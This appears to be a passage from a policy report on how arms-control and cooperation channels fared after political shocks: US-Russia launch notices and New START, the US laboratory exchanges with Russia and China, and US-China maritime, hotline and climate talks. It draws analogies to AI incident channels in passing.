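New START expired on 5 February 2026. The same day, the United States announced that it was resuming military dialogue with Russia after talks on Ukraine (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). In August, the United States and 40 other states called on all countries to give 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal but said Russia already sends such notifications to the United States on a reciprocal basis (Украина.ру, 2026, *Москва ответила на требование США уведомлять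 о запусках ракет за 24 часа*). The ministry was defending itself against criticism, so American confirmation would be useful.

| Shock | Continued | Stopped or did not resume |
|---|---|---|
| Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | New START inspections, data and notifications; naval reviews; launch notices | None of these |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | New START data and notifications; launch notices | Inspections; the treaty commission; naval reviews, as far as is known |
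| Russia's suspension of New START, February 2023 | Launch notices; American notices of major exercises | New START data and notifications |
| Expiry of New START, February 2026 | Launch notices, according to Russia | The treaty's legal limits on nuclear forces |

The launch notices might have ended in 2023 if only New START had required them. They had their own agreement, so Moscow could suspend the treaty without having to decide whether to stop warning Washington about missile tests.

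### Did these channels last because they constrained so little?

Lehman called the naval agreement "a good example of functional navy-to-navy process". Naval officers had a professional interest in it because they and their crews would be the first to die in a collision. That helps explain why the meetings stayed cordial in the early 1980s. It explains less about whether the meetings took place, because civilians made the important decisions in 1980 and 1985. Low publicity probably helped the meetings go ahead. The review continued through two years of complaints about Afghanistan that the public hardly noticed, but missed its date after the Pentagon made an announcement about it.

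Governments may instead keep these channels because they give up almost nothing by doing so. The naval agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. Following Colin Gray, the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argued that the United States was no less secure after Russia suspended New START than before. The events of 2022 and 2023 partly support the view that channels last when they demand little. Inspections, which let foreign officers examine missile bases, were among the first measures to stop, while brief notifications before test launches continued.

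But the numerical limits on nuclear weapons do not fit this explanation. When Russia suspended New START, both it and Washington said they would keep to the limits. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed, according to the Arms Control Association, so the limit may well have been holding it back. Russia therefore stopped the notifications, which restricted its forces very little, but promised to respect the limits, which restricted them more. That looks more like linkage. An article in Lawfare argues that Moscow made its compliance conditional to change American policy on Ukraine, and withholding information that Washington wanted was useful for that purpose. Washington also could not easily check Russia's promise once inspections and data sharing had stopped.

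The naval rules did impose some constraint. Harassing a ship is an easy way to drive it out of waters where it is collecting intelligence, and by Lehman's account the Soviets gave up some methods of harassment. Russian pilots went back to harassing ships when it suited them, as they did with the *Donald Cook*.

Shared danger explains the launch notices best. A country that tests a missile without warning risks a frightened response from the other side, so the notice protects the country that sends it. A report that a launcher has moved mainly helps the country that receives it, and the sender benefits only if it gets similar reports in return. When relations collapsed, Russia stopped reporting launcher movements but apparently kept sending launch notices.

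If a country's AI agent broke into a rival's network, the country's government would also have a selfish reason to explain quickly that the break-in was not an attack. Unlike a missile test, however, the break-in would expose the government to blame, so it might prefer to wait if the rival had not yet noticed.

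## Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories

The American and Russian laboratories that design nuclear weapons began working together in 1992, and American weapons scientists tried to start a similar programme with China in 1994. The Russian programme lasted about two decades, until the crisis over Ukraine. The Chinese one collapsed in 1999, two years after its first joint projects began. Both programmes faced suspicion that visiting scientists were spies, because the scientists let each other into secret sites, whereas officials on a hotline only exchange messages.

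### Guarding nuclear material in Russia

Contact between American and Soviet weapons scientists grew out of joint experiments on verifying nuclear tests, which followed the Reykjavik summit of 1986, according to PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear complex had hundreds of thousands of workers and over a million kilograms of material that could fuel bombs, in a country that was running out of money, Hecker (2016) recalls. A thief would have needed very little of that material, because a weapon takes as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for the US Congress.

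Siegfried Hecker was director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, when he and his Russian counterparts visited each other's laboratories in 1992. Their scientists started with joint research in physics and moved on to nuclear security once they knew each other. Hecker later edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, two volumes of recollections by American and Russian participants. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, the Arms Control Association's review, notes that these scientists had been designing ways to destroy each other's countries only months before they began working together.

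Most of the money came from the US government. In 1991 Congress authorised a programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who sponsored it, to help the former Soviet states secure their nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which owns the American weapons laboratories, added its own programme in 1995 for protecting, controlling and accounting for nuclear material. The programme protected the material with fences and metal doors, and controlled it with container seals and badges that admitted only certain people to a room. To account for the material, staff measured it and recorded it in a database so that managers would notice if any went missing.

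The Energy Department first expected to spend $400 million over seven years on 80 to 100 buildings, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* report of 2000. By then the department had found 332 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states that needed the equipment. It eventually spent more than $1 billion in Russia, where it was working at 25 sites by 2010. Seven of these sites belonged to the nuclear weapons complex and were in closed cities, which outsiders need permission to enter.

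Russia never gave the Americans full access. According to GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Energy Department was improving security for 192 tonnes of nuclear material, but Russian officials' fear of revealing secrets was holding up work on several hundred tonnes more. Almost a decade later, Russia still refused to include major plants in three closed cities. Fear of spying kept the Americans away from some of the material they most wanted to protect, but it did not end the programme.

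### Kosovo, Georgia and the end of the umbrella agreement

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March to June 1999, during the war in Kosovo, and Russia broke off most of its contact with the alliance, but the laboratory programme continued. GAO reported that by February 2000 the Energy Department had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings, though most of the 113 held only small amounts of material. Because this total is cumulative, it does not show whether Russia delayed visits or approvals during the bombing, so it may not reflect some damage to the programme.

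Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 did not stop the work either. In 2007 the Energy and Defense Departments had reported better security at 62 Russian warhead sites, according to GAO, and the Energy Department was still installing equipment at other nuclear sites in late 2010. By then GAO had begun to question whether Russia's leaders were committed to the cooperation. The war may have contributed to this doubt, but as early as 2003 GAO blamed slow progress on Russia's refusal to open many sites and saw little reason to expect a change.

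In June 2013 Russia let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement expire. The agreement had given American staff the immunities and other legal protections they needed to work in Russia. The two governments replaced it with a narrower arrangement that let the Energy Department continue working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, but ended work with the Russian defence ministry. No crisis forced Russia to cut back the cooperation, and it did so nine months before it annexed Crimea, so the conflict over Ukraine does not explain the whole decline.

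### How the Russian programme ended

The United States was the first to suspend cooperation after Russia annexed Crimea. In April 2014 the US Energy Department wrote to Rosatom that it was suspending cooperation on nuclear energy because of events in Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from US nuclear cooperation*. The United States did not suspend the security work, which protected Americans as well as Russians. It had expected much of that work to continue until 2018.

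Russia ended most of that work in December. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, relayed a Boston Globe report that about 40 people met in Moscow to discuss the programme, and that on 16 December the two sides signed a three-page declaration ending it on New Year's Day. The Americans lost access to Rosatom's sites. Russia withheld cooperation that the Americans wanted to keep after the United States had withheld cooperation it thought it could spare. Linkage explains this sequence fairly well.

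But the programme had also lost support in Washington. That month Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear material security in Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). Congress has largely banned such new spending since. The Americans might have had little to offer even if Russia had wanted to continue.

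American money had helped start the programme, but it became a reason to end it. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told the American public broadcaster PRI (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer sustain the message that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". Rosatom said it would return to cooperation "strictly on the basis of equality". *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a post by Bunn for Harvard's Belfer Center, also called for a dialogue of equals to replace the donor-recipient relationship.

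Some of the work was unfinished when Russia ended the cooperation. At one site, the Americans had agreed to spend $1 million moving the guards' building so that the guards could respond faster, and $300,000 on new alarm software, but Russia had not yet signed. At another site, several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors were only partly installed. Russia said it would pay for the remaining work itself. American officials have had few ways to find out whether it did, and the Russian government refused GAO's request to interview Russian officials for its 2020 audit.

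A few smaller exchanges continued. The United States and Russia kept removing Russian-made highly enriched uranium from third countries, and American specialists helped Russia's civilian nuclear regulator with 11 regulations. These projects were less visible than having American staff inside a weapons site, and the work in third countries did not imply that Russia needed help at home.

In October 2016 Russia also withdrew from most of the agreements that remained. President Vladimir Putin suspended a deal under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Two days later his government suspended the 2013 agreement on nuclear research and terminated another on converting Russian research reactors to a fuel less useful for bombs. The government said it had suspended the research agreement instead of terminating it so that work could resume if relations improved, according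 to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

These steps had less effect than the headlines implied. The panel of independent experts points out that most joint projects had used other agreements, and that when Russia terminated the reactor agreement, it only confirmed what had already happened in 2014. The suspension left the two governments a legal way to resume cooperation, but neither is known to have used it in the ten years since.

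Russian officials say Washington exploited Russia's weakness in the 1990s. Hecker disagrees when it comes to the nuclear programme. He argues that Russia's nuclear complex never collapsed and lost no secrets, and that American help let Russia dismantle weapons safely. He has a stake in the programme's reputation, but Russian contributors to his book also describe what their side gained, and both countries avoided the thefts they had feared most.

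### Getting to know China's bomb designers

American contact with China's weapons scientists began soon after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew asked for rock samples from the test tunnels and took them home for his former colleagues to analyse. They wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion, which helps outsiders estimate the size of a test.

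Only two of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 were weapons scientists. The other three knew about nuclear weapons but worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker writes that their Chinese hosts knew this. So both governments understood early on that an exchange between weapons laboratories was also a way to learn about a rival.

In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos and the other two American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Hecker and four colleagues went to China that October and visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They found the facilities primitive, and the scientists talked candidly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. But while the Americans were there, the academy conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur, and their hosts did not mention it.

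Hecker wanted a programme like the Russian one, in which scientists would begin with basic research and build enough trust to discuss weapons safety. The US government approved a narrower programme, and in July 1994 the State Department asked for exchanges that would initially cover only arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials from six agencies oversaw the American side. The programme sent no money to China, and each country provided its own staff and equipment.

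Hecker thinks the supervision was stifling. He writes that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had just built with Chinese weapons scientists because the supervision kept the Americans from following up on the research they had discussed in Mianyang. Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's part of the exchanges, is more positive. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), she writes that the scientists' authority came from this close oversight. The officials worried about spying and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, so they might never have approved the version of the exchanges that Hecker preferred.

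In 1996 the Americans proposed comparing seismic data from mining explosions in the two countries, which would help monitors tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The Chinese institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data could reveal the power of its past tests. Agnew's rock samples suggest that this fear was reasonable.

The scientists did manage some useful work. In August 1997 American specialists held a workshop in Beijing on nuclear export controls, and 18 people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

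The largest joint project was a demonstration near Beijing in June 1998. The two sides set up a complete system for protecting real nuclear material in a vault at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre. The Chinese supplied the vault, the material and instruments for measuring it, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The aim was to convince Chinese officials and nuclear managers that the separate technologies could work as one system. American and Chinese scientists had already begun planning to use the system at a working nuclear site.

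### The Cox Report

The scandal that ended the exchanges grew out of a 1998 investigation by the US House of Representatives into whether American companies had given China missile technology when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. In October the investigating committee, chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American warhead carried on submarines.

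The committee completed its classified report in January 1999 and published a shorter version in May. It charged that China had stolen classified information on all of the most advanced US thermonuclear warheads. According to the report's chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, China had collected this information over two decades, partly through "extensive interactions with scientists" from the American weapons laboratories. The committee was therefore blaming the exchanges, as well as individual spies, for the losses.

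On 6 March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that the laboratory had dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, for security violations. Prosecutors later charged Lee with copying restricted data to an insecure computer, but never with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him when he was released. In 2000 the newspaper acknowledged that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious" but says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

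Scholars at Stanford University reviewed the Cox Report and found that some important facts were wrong and some conclusions "unwarranted". They also complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from published sources. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from inside the government that the Energy Department keeps in its public archive, disputes the suggestion that weapons scientists had met without supervision. It describes "elaborate controls" that were in place from the beginning.

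A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah gave the most balanced assessment in April 1999, in a report to the head of American intelligence. The panel agreed with Cox that China had obtained classified information by spying, including at least basic design information on several modern weapons. But it thought China had probably used this information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones, and it found no sign yet that the stolen information had changed China's deployed forces. It also urged the government to weigh the benefits of contact between the laboratories against the risks.

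The informant came forward in 1995, before the programme's workshops began in 1996 and its joint projects in 1997, so China cannot have learned what was in his documents from those projects. It might have learned something from earlier visits, which had gone on since 1978, but the programme that Congress attacked was more tightly controlled than those visits.

### Two shocks in one spring

On 7 May 1999, while this scandal was still growing, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign over Kosovo, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but few people in China believed it, and Beijing suspended military contacts and other talks. The Cox committee published its report less than three weeks later.

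The laboratory programme stopped that year. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and the Chinese government cut all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. Hecker blames the Cox Report and does not mention the embassy bombing. The bombing must have made it harder for Chinese officials to argue for patience, but China's later behaviour suggests that Hecker is right about the main cause.

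In January 2004 Hecker visited Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, who wanted to resume the exchanges. Hu explained that General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons work, required a letter from a senior American official stating that the past cooperation was "legal and mutually beneficial". This requirement was a response to the Cox Report, not to the Belgrade embassy bombing.

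The report had hurt the Chinese scientists at home. Before 1999 the Chinese public knew little about the country's nuclear weapons programme, and many people believed the American claim that the programme's success depended on theft. Hu said the accusations had damaged the academy, Qian and himself. Other Chinese scientists told Hecker that even relatives and friends seemed to believe the accusations. The government held a gala to honour its weapons pioneers, but this apparently did not repair the damage.

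Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, tried to obtain the letter. Other officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept that the cooperation had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, because calling it beneficial would contradict the Cox Report. Brooks eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it. Barack Obama supported resuming the exchanges when he ran for president in 2008, but his administration did not provide the wording either.

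Both governments said they wanted the exchanges back, but the exchanges remained closed over a statement about China's past conduct. A letter would have cost very little money and revealed no secrets, but it would have required American politicians to say that China had dealt honestly with them. Qian could not easily accept less after his public humiliation.

### The route through civilian institutes

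Other nuclear contacts recovered, and some never stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to work with its Chinese counterpart on power station safety. Chinese weapons scientists also kept meeting American academics, including groups from Stanford and the US National Academy of Sciences. China broke off contact with the institutions that the Cox Report had discredited, but not with people who could discuss similar subjects from a university.

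The Energy Department's laboratories resumed their work with China, mainly with its civilian institutes. They used a separate agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, according to *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (2011), a review by Sandia. In 2005 they held another demonstration at the institute that had hosted the 1998 one. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with large stocks of radioactive material and removed thousands of radioactive sources from other places.

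In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security centre on the outskirts of Beijing. It opened on 18 March 2016 and trains people from China and the wider region. Hecker considers it one of the most modern of its kind. He believes Chinese weapons sites also benefited, because they could learn from the civilian institutes, but he admits the Americans lost the contacts they would need to check.

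By the end of 2016, the United States had a working nuclear security partnership with China and very little left of the one with Russia. It is therefore too simple to call the Russian programme a success and the Chinese one a failure. The weapons laboratories' exchange with China has never resumed, but work on its most practical purpose, protecting nuclear material, restarted through another channel after about five years.

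Some specialists wanted to go further. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, proposed restarting the laboratory exchanges with less sensitive subjects, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Hecker had recommended roughly the same approach 20 years earlier.

### Why the Russian programme lasted longer

The most obvious difference between the Russian and Chinese exchanges is money. Russian institutes received equipment and contracts when their own government could barely pay them, so they had a strong reason to defend the programme. This fits Ernst Haas's argument that cooperation lasts when organised groups would lose if it ended. China received no money, and Washington had limited the exchanges to work that interested few people at the Chinese weapons academy. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees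 worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The academy mostly wanted joint research in basic science, which the Americans had excluded.

But money cannot explain the whole difference, because it later hurt the Russian programme. Moscow found American help easier to accept in 1995, when Russia was desperate, than in 2014, when it could pay for its own security fences. A channel that depends on one side being poor is likely to lose support as that side recovers.

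The danger was also easier to see in Russia than in China. Both governments feared that unpaid guards or scientists would sell material or skills. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China but did not. Security at the Chinese institute he visited in 1994 was lax or absent, which he attributed to isolation and inexperience. When he raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues ten years later, they first told him it was not a problem in China, but they became more interested as the Olympics approached.

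Hecker credits much of the success in Russia to trust between individuals. The scientists there treated each other as equals and met often, whereas supervisors in Washington interrupted the relationships forming with China. The history only partly supports him. Hu Side wanted to resume work with people he knew and liked, but Qian overruled him. In Russia, some 20 years of friendship did not save the programme in 2014. Personal trust probably helped scientists solve problems their governments allowed them to work on, but it gave them little power to continue when a government wanted to stop.

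Suspicion of spying affected the two programmes differently. Russia mostly dealt with it in advance by keeping Americans out of certain sites, and both sides learned to work within those limits. In the United States, suspicion of China became a public scandal. The controls on the exchanges may have kept secrets safe, but few voters or members of Congress knew about them, so they did not protect the programme. Supporters also could not truthfully promise that China would learn nothing, because each side took part to learn about the other. Officials defending an AI incident channel after a model had been stolen would face the same difficulty.

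Domestic politics made the scandal worse. Republicans in Congress wanted to blame Bill Clinton's policy of engagement with China for the loss of technology. The exchanges had also lost their strongest supporter in the Energy Department, Charles Curtis, who left in 1997. When the scandal broke, they had produced only some workshops and one demonstration. The Nunn-Lugar program was harder to oppose until Russia annexed Crimea, because it had sponsors from both parties and visible results from more than a billion dollars of spending.

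### The limits of the comparison

NATO's Kosovo campaign angered both Moscow and Beijing in the spring of 1999, but only the laboratory exchanges with China stopped. This is an imperfect natural experiment, because the bombs killed Chinese citizens but no Russian diplomats, and only China was facing the Cox Report. We cannot tell whether the Chinese exchanges would have survived either the bombing or the report alone.

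The Russian programme never faced a comparable accusation that its meetings had helped a rival steal warhead designs. The disputes over Kosovo and Georgia concerned other countries, so officials could keep them separate from joint work on fences and alarms at nuclear sites. The Russian programme may therefore have been no more resilient than the Chinese one, and simply faced less damaging disputes in its first decade. It was also seven years old by 1999, while the joint projects with China had run for only two years.

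We also can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most. The Russian exchange had more American money, closer personal ties and broader support in Congress, and it addressed a more visible danger. To separate these factors, we would need other cases, such as a well-funded exchange that faced a spying scandal early, or an unfunded exchange that survived one.

Much of the evidence comes from Americans who ran or paid for the exchanges, and Hecker is the main witness for both programmes. His account of what Hu and Qian thought is valuable but second-hand. Chinese records might show that the Belgrade embassy bombing mattered more than he suggests, or that Beijing had already decided it had learned enough.

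A third exchange, between Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories, began in the early 1990s, and Hecker found evidence in Russian sources that it continues. In 2020 the head of the Chinese academy sent the Russian laboratories medical supplies and a letter about their long friendship. The scientists seem to have concentrated on weapons research and paid little attention to security, which Washington had thought the safest subject. It is unknown whether China paid for any of the exchange. It has outlasted both American programmes, but it has not faced the same kind of rivalry, because Moscow and Beijing grew closer during those years.

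## US-China military and climate channels

The Chinese and American militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Beijing often stops military talks to protest about something else, but unlike the two countries' weapons laboratories, the militaries have resumed talks after every crisis. In August 2022, Beijing also stopped climate talks over an American politician's visit to Taiwan.

### A consultation agreement, a telephone line and a set of rules

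US defense secretary William Cohen signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing in January 1998. It was meant to give the two countries "a stable channel for consultations" about how their ships and aircraft operated, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a review for the US Congress, calls it an agreement "to talk about talking". It set no rules for manoeuvring or for communicating during a crisis. China sent mainly naval officers to the meetings, although its air force and maritime police were involved in many of the encounters that worried the Americans.

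The United States also wanted a telephone line to the Chinese military. In December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996. Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." In November 2007, China agreed to a line between the two defence ministries, which opened in 2008. Either ministry can decline a call that the other requests.

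In 2014 the two militaries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they extended them to encounters in the air. Under the rules, crews should keep a safe distance and communicate clearly, but the rules are not legally binding. Delegates to the annual maritime meeting review how well each side has followed them. They did so in November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

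These arrangements leave the main dispute unsettled. China says it can refuse foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States says any country's military may operate there. Even when a Chinese pilot keeps the agreed distance from an American surveillance plane, his government still thinks the plane should not be there.

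### The Belgrade bombing

The military contacts that China suspended after the 1999 Belgrade bombing recovered fairly quickly, and Kan describes them as close again in 2000. The maritime meetings were disrupted more. They were supposed to be annual, but the April 2002 session was only the third, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002). The bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision probably account for the missing meetings.

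Washington could give China much of what it wanted after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Darryl Johnson, a former State Department official, recalled in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an interview from an archive of American diplomats' memories, that the US government apologised and paid for the damage to the embassy. China's weapons scientists wanted the US government to contradict the Cox Report, which was harder than admitting to a bombing that nobody in Washington defended.

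### Twelve hours without an answer

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American plane, with 24 people aboard, made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concluded that Wang had apparently misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the American crew.

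Prueher was by then the US ambassador in Beijing and had many Chinese telephone numbers. He started calling the foreign ministry as soon as he heard about the collision, but nobody took his calls. He says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that the ministry finally summoned him at about nine that night. Johnson puts the meeting at 7 pm but also describes it as "almost 12 hours after the event", which fits Prueher's time better.

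| Beijing time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 April, 9:07 am | The planes collide |
| 1 April, 9:33 am | The American plane lands on Hainan |
| 1 April, about 9 pm | The foreign ministry receives Prueher |
| 1 April, about 10 pm | China announces the collision |
| 3 April, about midnight | An American general sees the crew |
| 12 April | The crew leaves China |

The Chinese government seems to have been silent mainly because it was confused. Johnson heard later that most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, and the foreign ministry apparently had no round-the-clock staff. Admiral Dennis Blair, Prueher's successor in the Pacific, learned years later at a seminar in Beijing that officials on Hainan had sent the capital five reports of the collision, all different. Chinese participants told him the government hadn't worked out what to do.

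The confusion lasted beyond the first day. The foreign ministry promised the Americans access to the crew, but officers on Hainan delayed it. When President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America on 4 April, the negotiations almost stopped, because he had not delegated them to anyone.

A better telephone line would probably not have helped much that Sunday, because someone in Beijing also needed to know what had happened and have permission to talk about it. An earlier warning had failed for similar reasons. A few weeks before the collision, Blair had the American defence attaché tell the Chinese military that pilots from Hainan were flying dangerously close to American planes, but Blair never found out whether the message went further than the officers who met the attaché.

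Prueher ended the standoff with a letter saying the United States was sorry about Wang's death and that the airfield had not heard the American pilot's request to land. American officials insisted the letter was not an apology, but China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, called it one in his memoirs. Prueher thinks China showed restraint partly because it traded with the United States and wanted to host the 2008 Olympics and join the World Trade Organization.

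Washington then reduced military contacts. A Pentagon memo of 30 April outlined a suspension, but after the White House objected, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead limited contacts and had each one approved separately, saying that "it really wasn't business as usual". The maritime talks resumed within about a year of the collision, and Rumsfeld restarted the main defence talks in late 2002.

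### The eight measures of August 2022

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China fired missiles during military exercises around the island, and on 5 August its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China was cancelling three kinds of military contact with the United States and suspending cooperation in five other areas (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

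| Channel | China's decision | Resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | June 2024, with a large deportation flight | Almost 23 months |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No announced date known | Unknown |
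| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | No announced date known | Unknown |
| Work against illegal drugs | Suspended | November 2023, by agreement at Woodside | 15 months |
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022, by agreement in Bali | 3 months |

All three military contacts resumed, even though China had "cancelled" rather than "suspended" them. China had not withdrawn from the 1998 agreement underlying the maritime meetings, so the two militaries did not have to negotiate a new agreement to resume them.

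China kept the contacts it most needed when it suspended others in August 2022. Its list of suspensions left out trade and the telephone link between the defence ministries, although UA.News reports that it suspended a military hotline that month. Xi Jinping was also still willing to meet Joe Biden in Bali three months later.

### Climate as a test of functionalism

David Mitrany's theory implies that climate talks should survive a quarrel about Taiwan. The United States and China are the two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, both suffer from climate change, and neither can stop it alone. Their climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for years and had announced a joint working group on reducing emissions at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021.

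But China had already said that it would not keep climate separate from the rest of the relationship. In September 2021 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert. China acted on this position 11 months later by suspending the climate talks. Kerry complained that the suspension punished the whole world rather than the United States.

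The climate talks recovered first. At their meeting in Bali in November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed to resume them, while a UN climate conference was under way in Egypt and poorer countries were pressing both governments to cooperate. A shared problem may not stop a government from suspending talks, but it can give both sides a respectable reason to resume them. The interruption was probably longer than three months, because Kerry did not go to Beijing for full negotiations until July 2023.

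Mitrany's defenders could say that the climate talks were too political to be a fair test, since presidents appointed the envoys and the talks touched on coal, trade and national growth. That defence is harder to make for the police work on China's list. Tracing drug shipments and deporting migrants is specialised, routine work of the kind that functionalists expect to last, but China stopped it on the same day as the climate talks and took much longer to restore it.

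The United States wanted cooperation on drugs and deportations more than China did, while both countries wanted something from the climate talks. That difference is a better explanation for the order in which these channels resumed than how technical each one was.

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement, which removed much of what the two governments had to negotiate. Climate talks could recover from a dispute about Taiwan because both governments still wanted them, but they were much more vulnerable once one government had lost interest.

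### The balloon and the declined call

In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, but the US government said it was for surveillance. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing that both governments had planned to help repair relations. On 4 February an American fighter jet shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

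The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, the same day, but China declined the call. Its defense ministry later said that by using force, the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The two refusals had different causes. In 2001, officials in Beijing did not answer because they did not know what to say. By 2023 they had reformed their crisis procedures, and Blair recalls them proudly presenting the new system at the seminar he attended. Wei's ministry knew what had happened and chose not to talk. Better staffing can fix the problem Beijing had in 2001, but not a deliberate refusal to talk.

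The incident also counts against the confidence-building theory, which predicts that rivals will use an accident line when something alarming happens. The danger was low, since nobody expected a war over the balloon, and Wei might have answered if the two countries' ships had been firing at each other. But if a government declines calls in small crises, its rival has little reason to rely on the line in a large one.

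The Americans also withheld contact as a punishment when they postponed Blinken's visit. He went to Beijing in June and asked China to restore military communication, but China did not agree until Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November.

### The seat-belt argument

Chinese critics say these channels make the sea less safe. They argue that American ships and planes come too close to China, and that a reliable way of avoiding accidents lets them come even closer, just as a seat belt can make a driver feel safe enough to speed. In their view, the risk of a collision helps China because it might persuade the Americans to stay away.

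The economist Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks. Later research has mostly found that seat belts save lives anyway, so the effect can be real without cancelling out the benefit.

The Chinese military came close to this position at a maritime meeting in Honolulu in October 2010. According to Kan, its delegates denied that an accident could happen. They said any collision would be the United States' fault if American operations continued. Other Chinese officials have been less rigid. That December, Defence Minister Liang Guanglie acknowledged that accidents could raise tension and compared them to a gun going off while someone cleans it.

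The usual American reply is that the flights are lawful and will continue with or without a safety agreement. Events after the 2001 collision mostly support this. According to Blair, the United States stopped surveillance flights near China for a couple of months, then resumed them with fighters close by. The collision therefore brought more armed aircraft into the area. Blair also says Chinese pilots were much more disciplined afterwards.

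The Americans can also point out that China has operated in US exclusive economic zones without asking permission, although it expects others to ask before doing the same off its coast. Its navy did so around Hawaii and Guam in 2012, and sent spy ships into the same zones during exercises in 2014.

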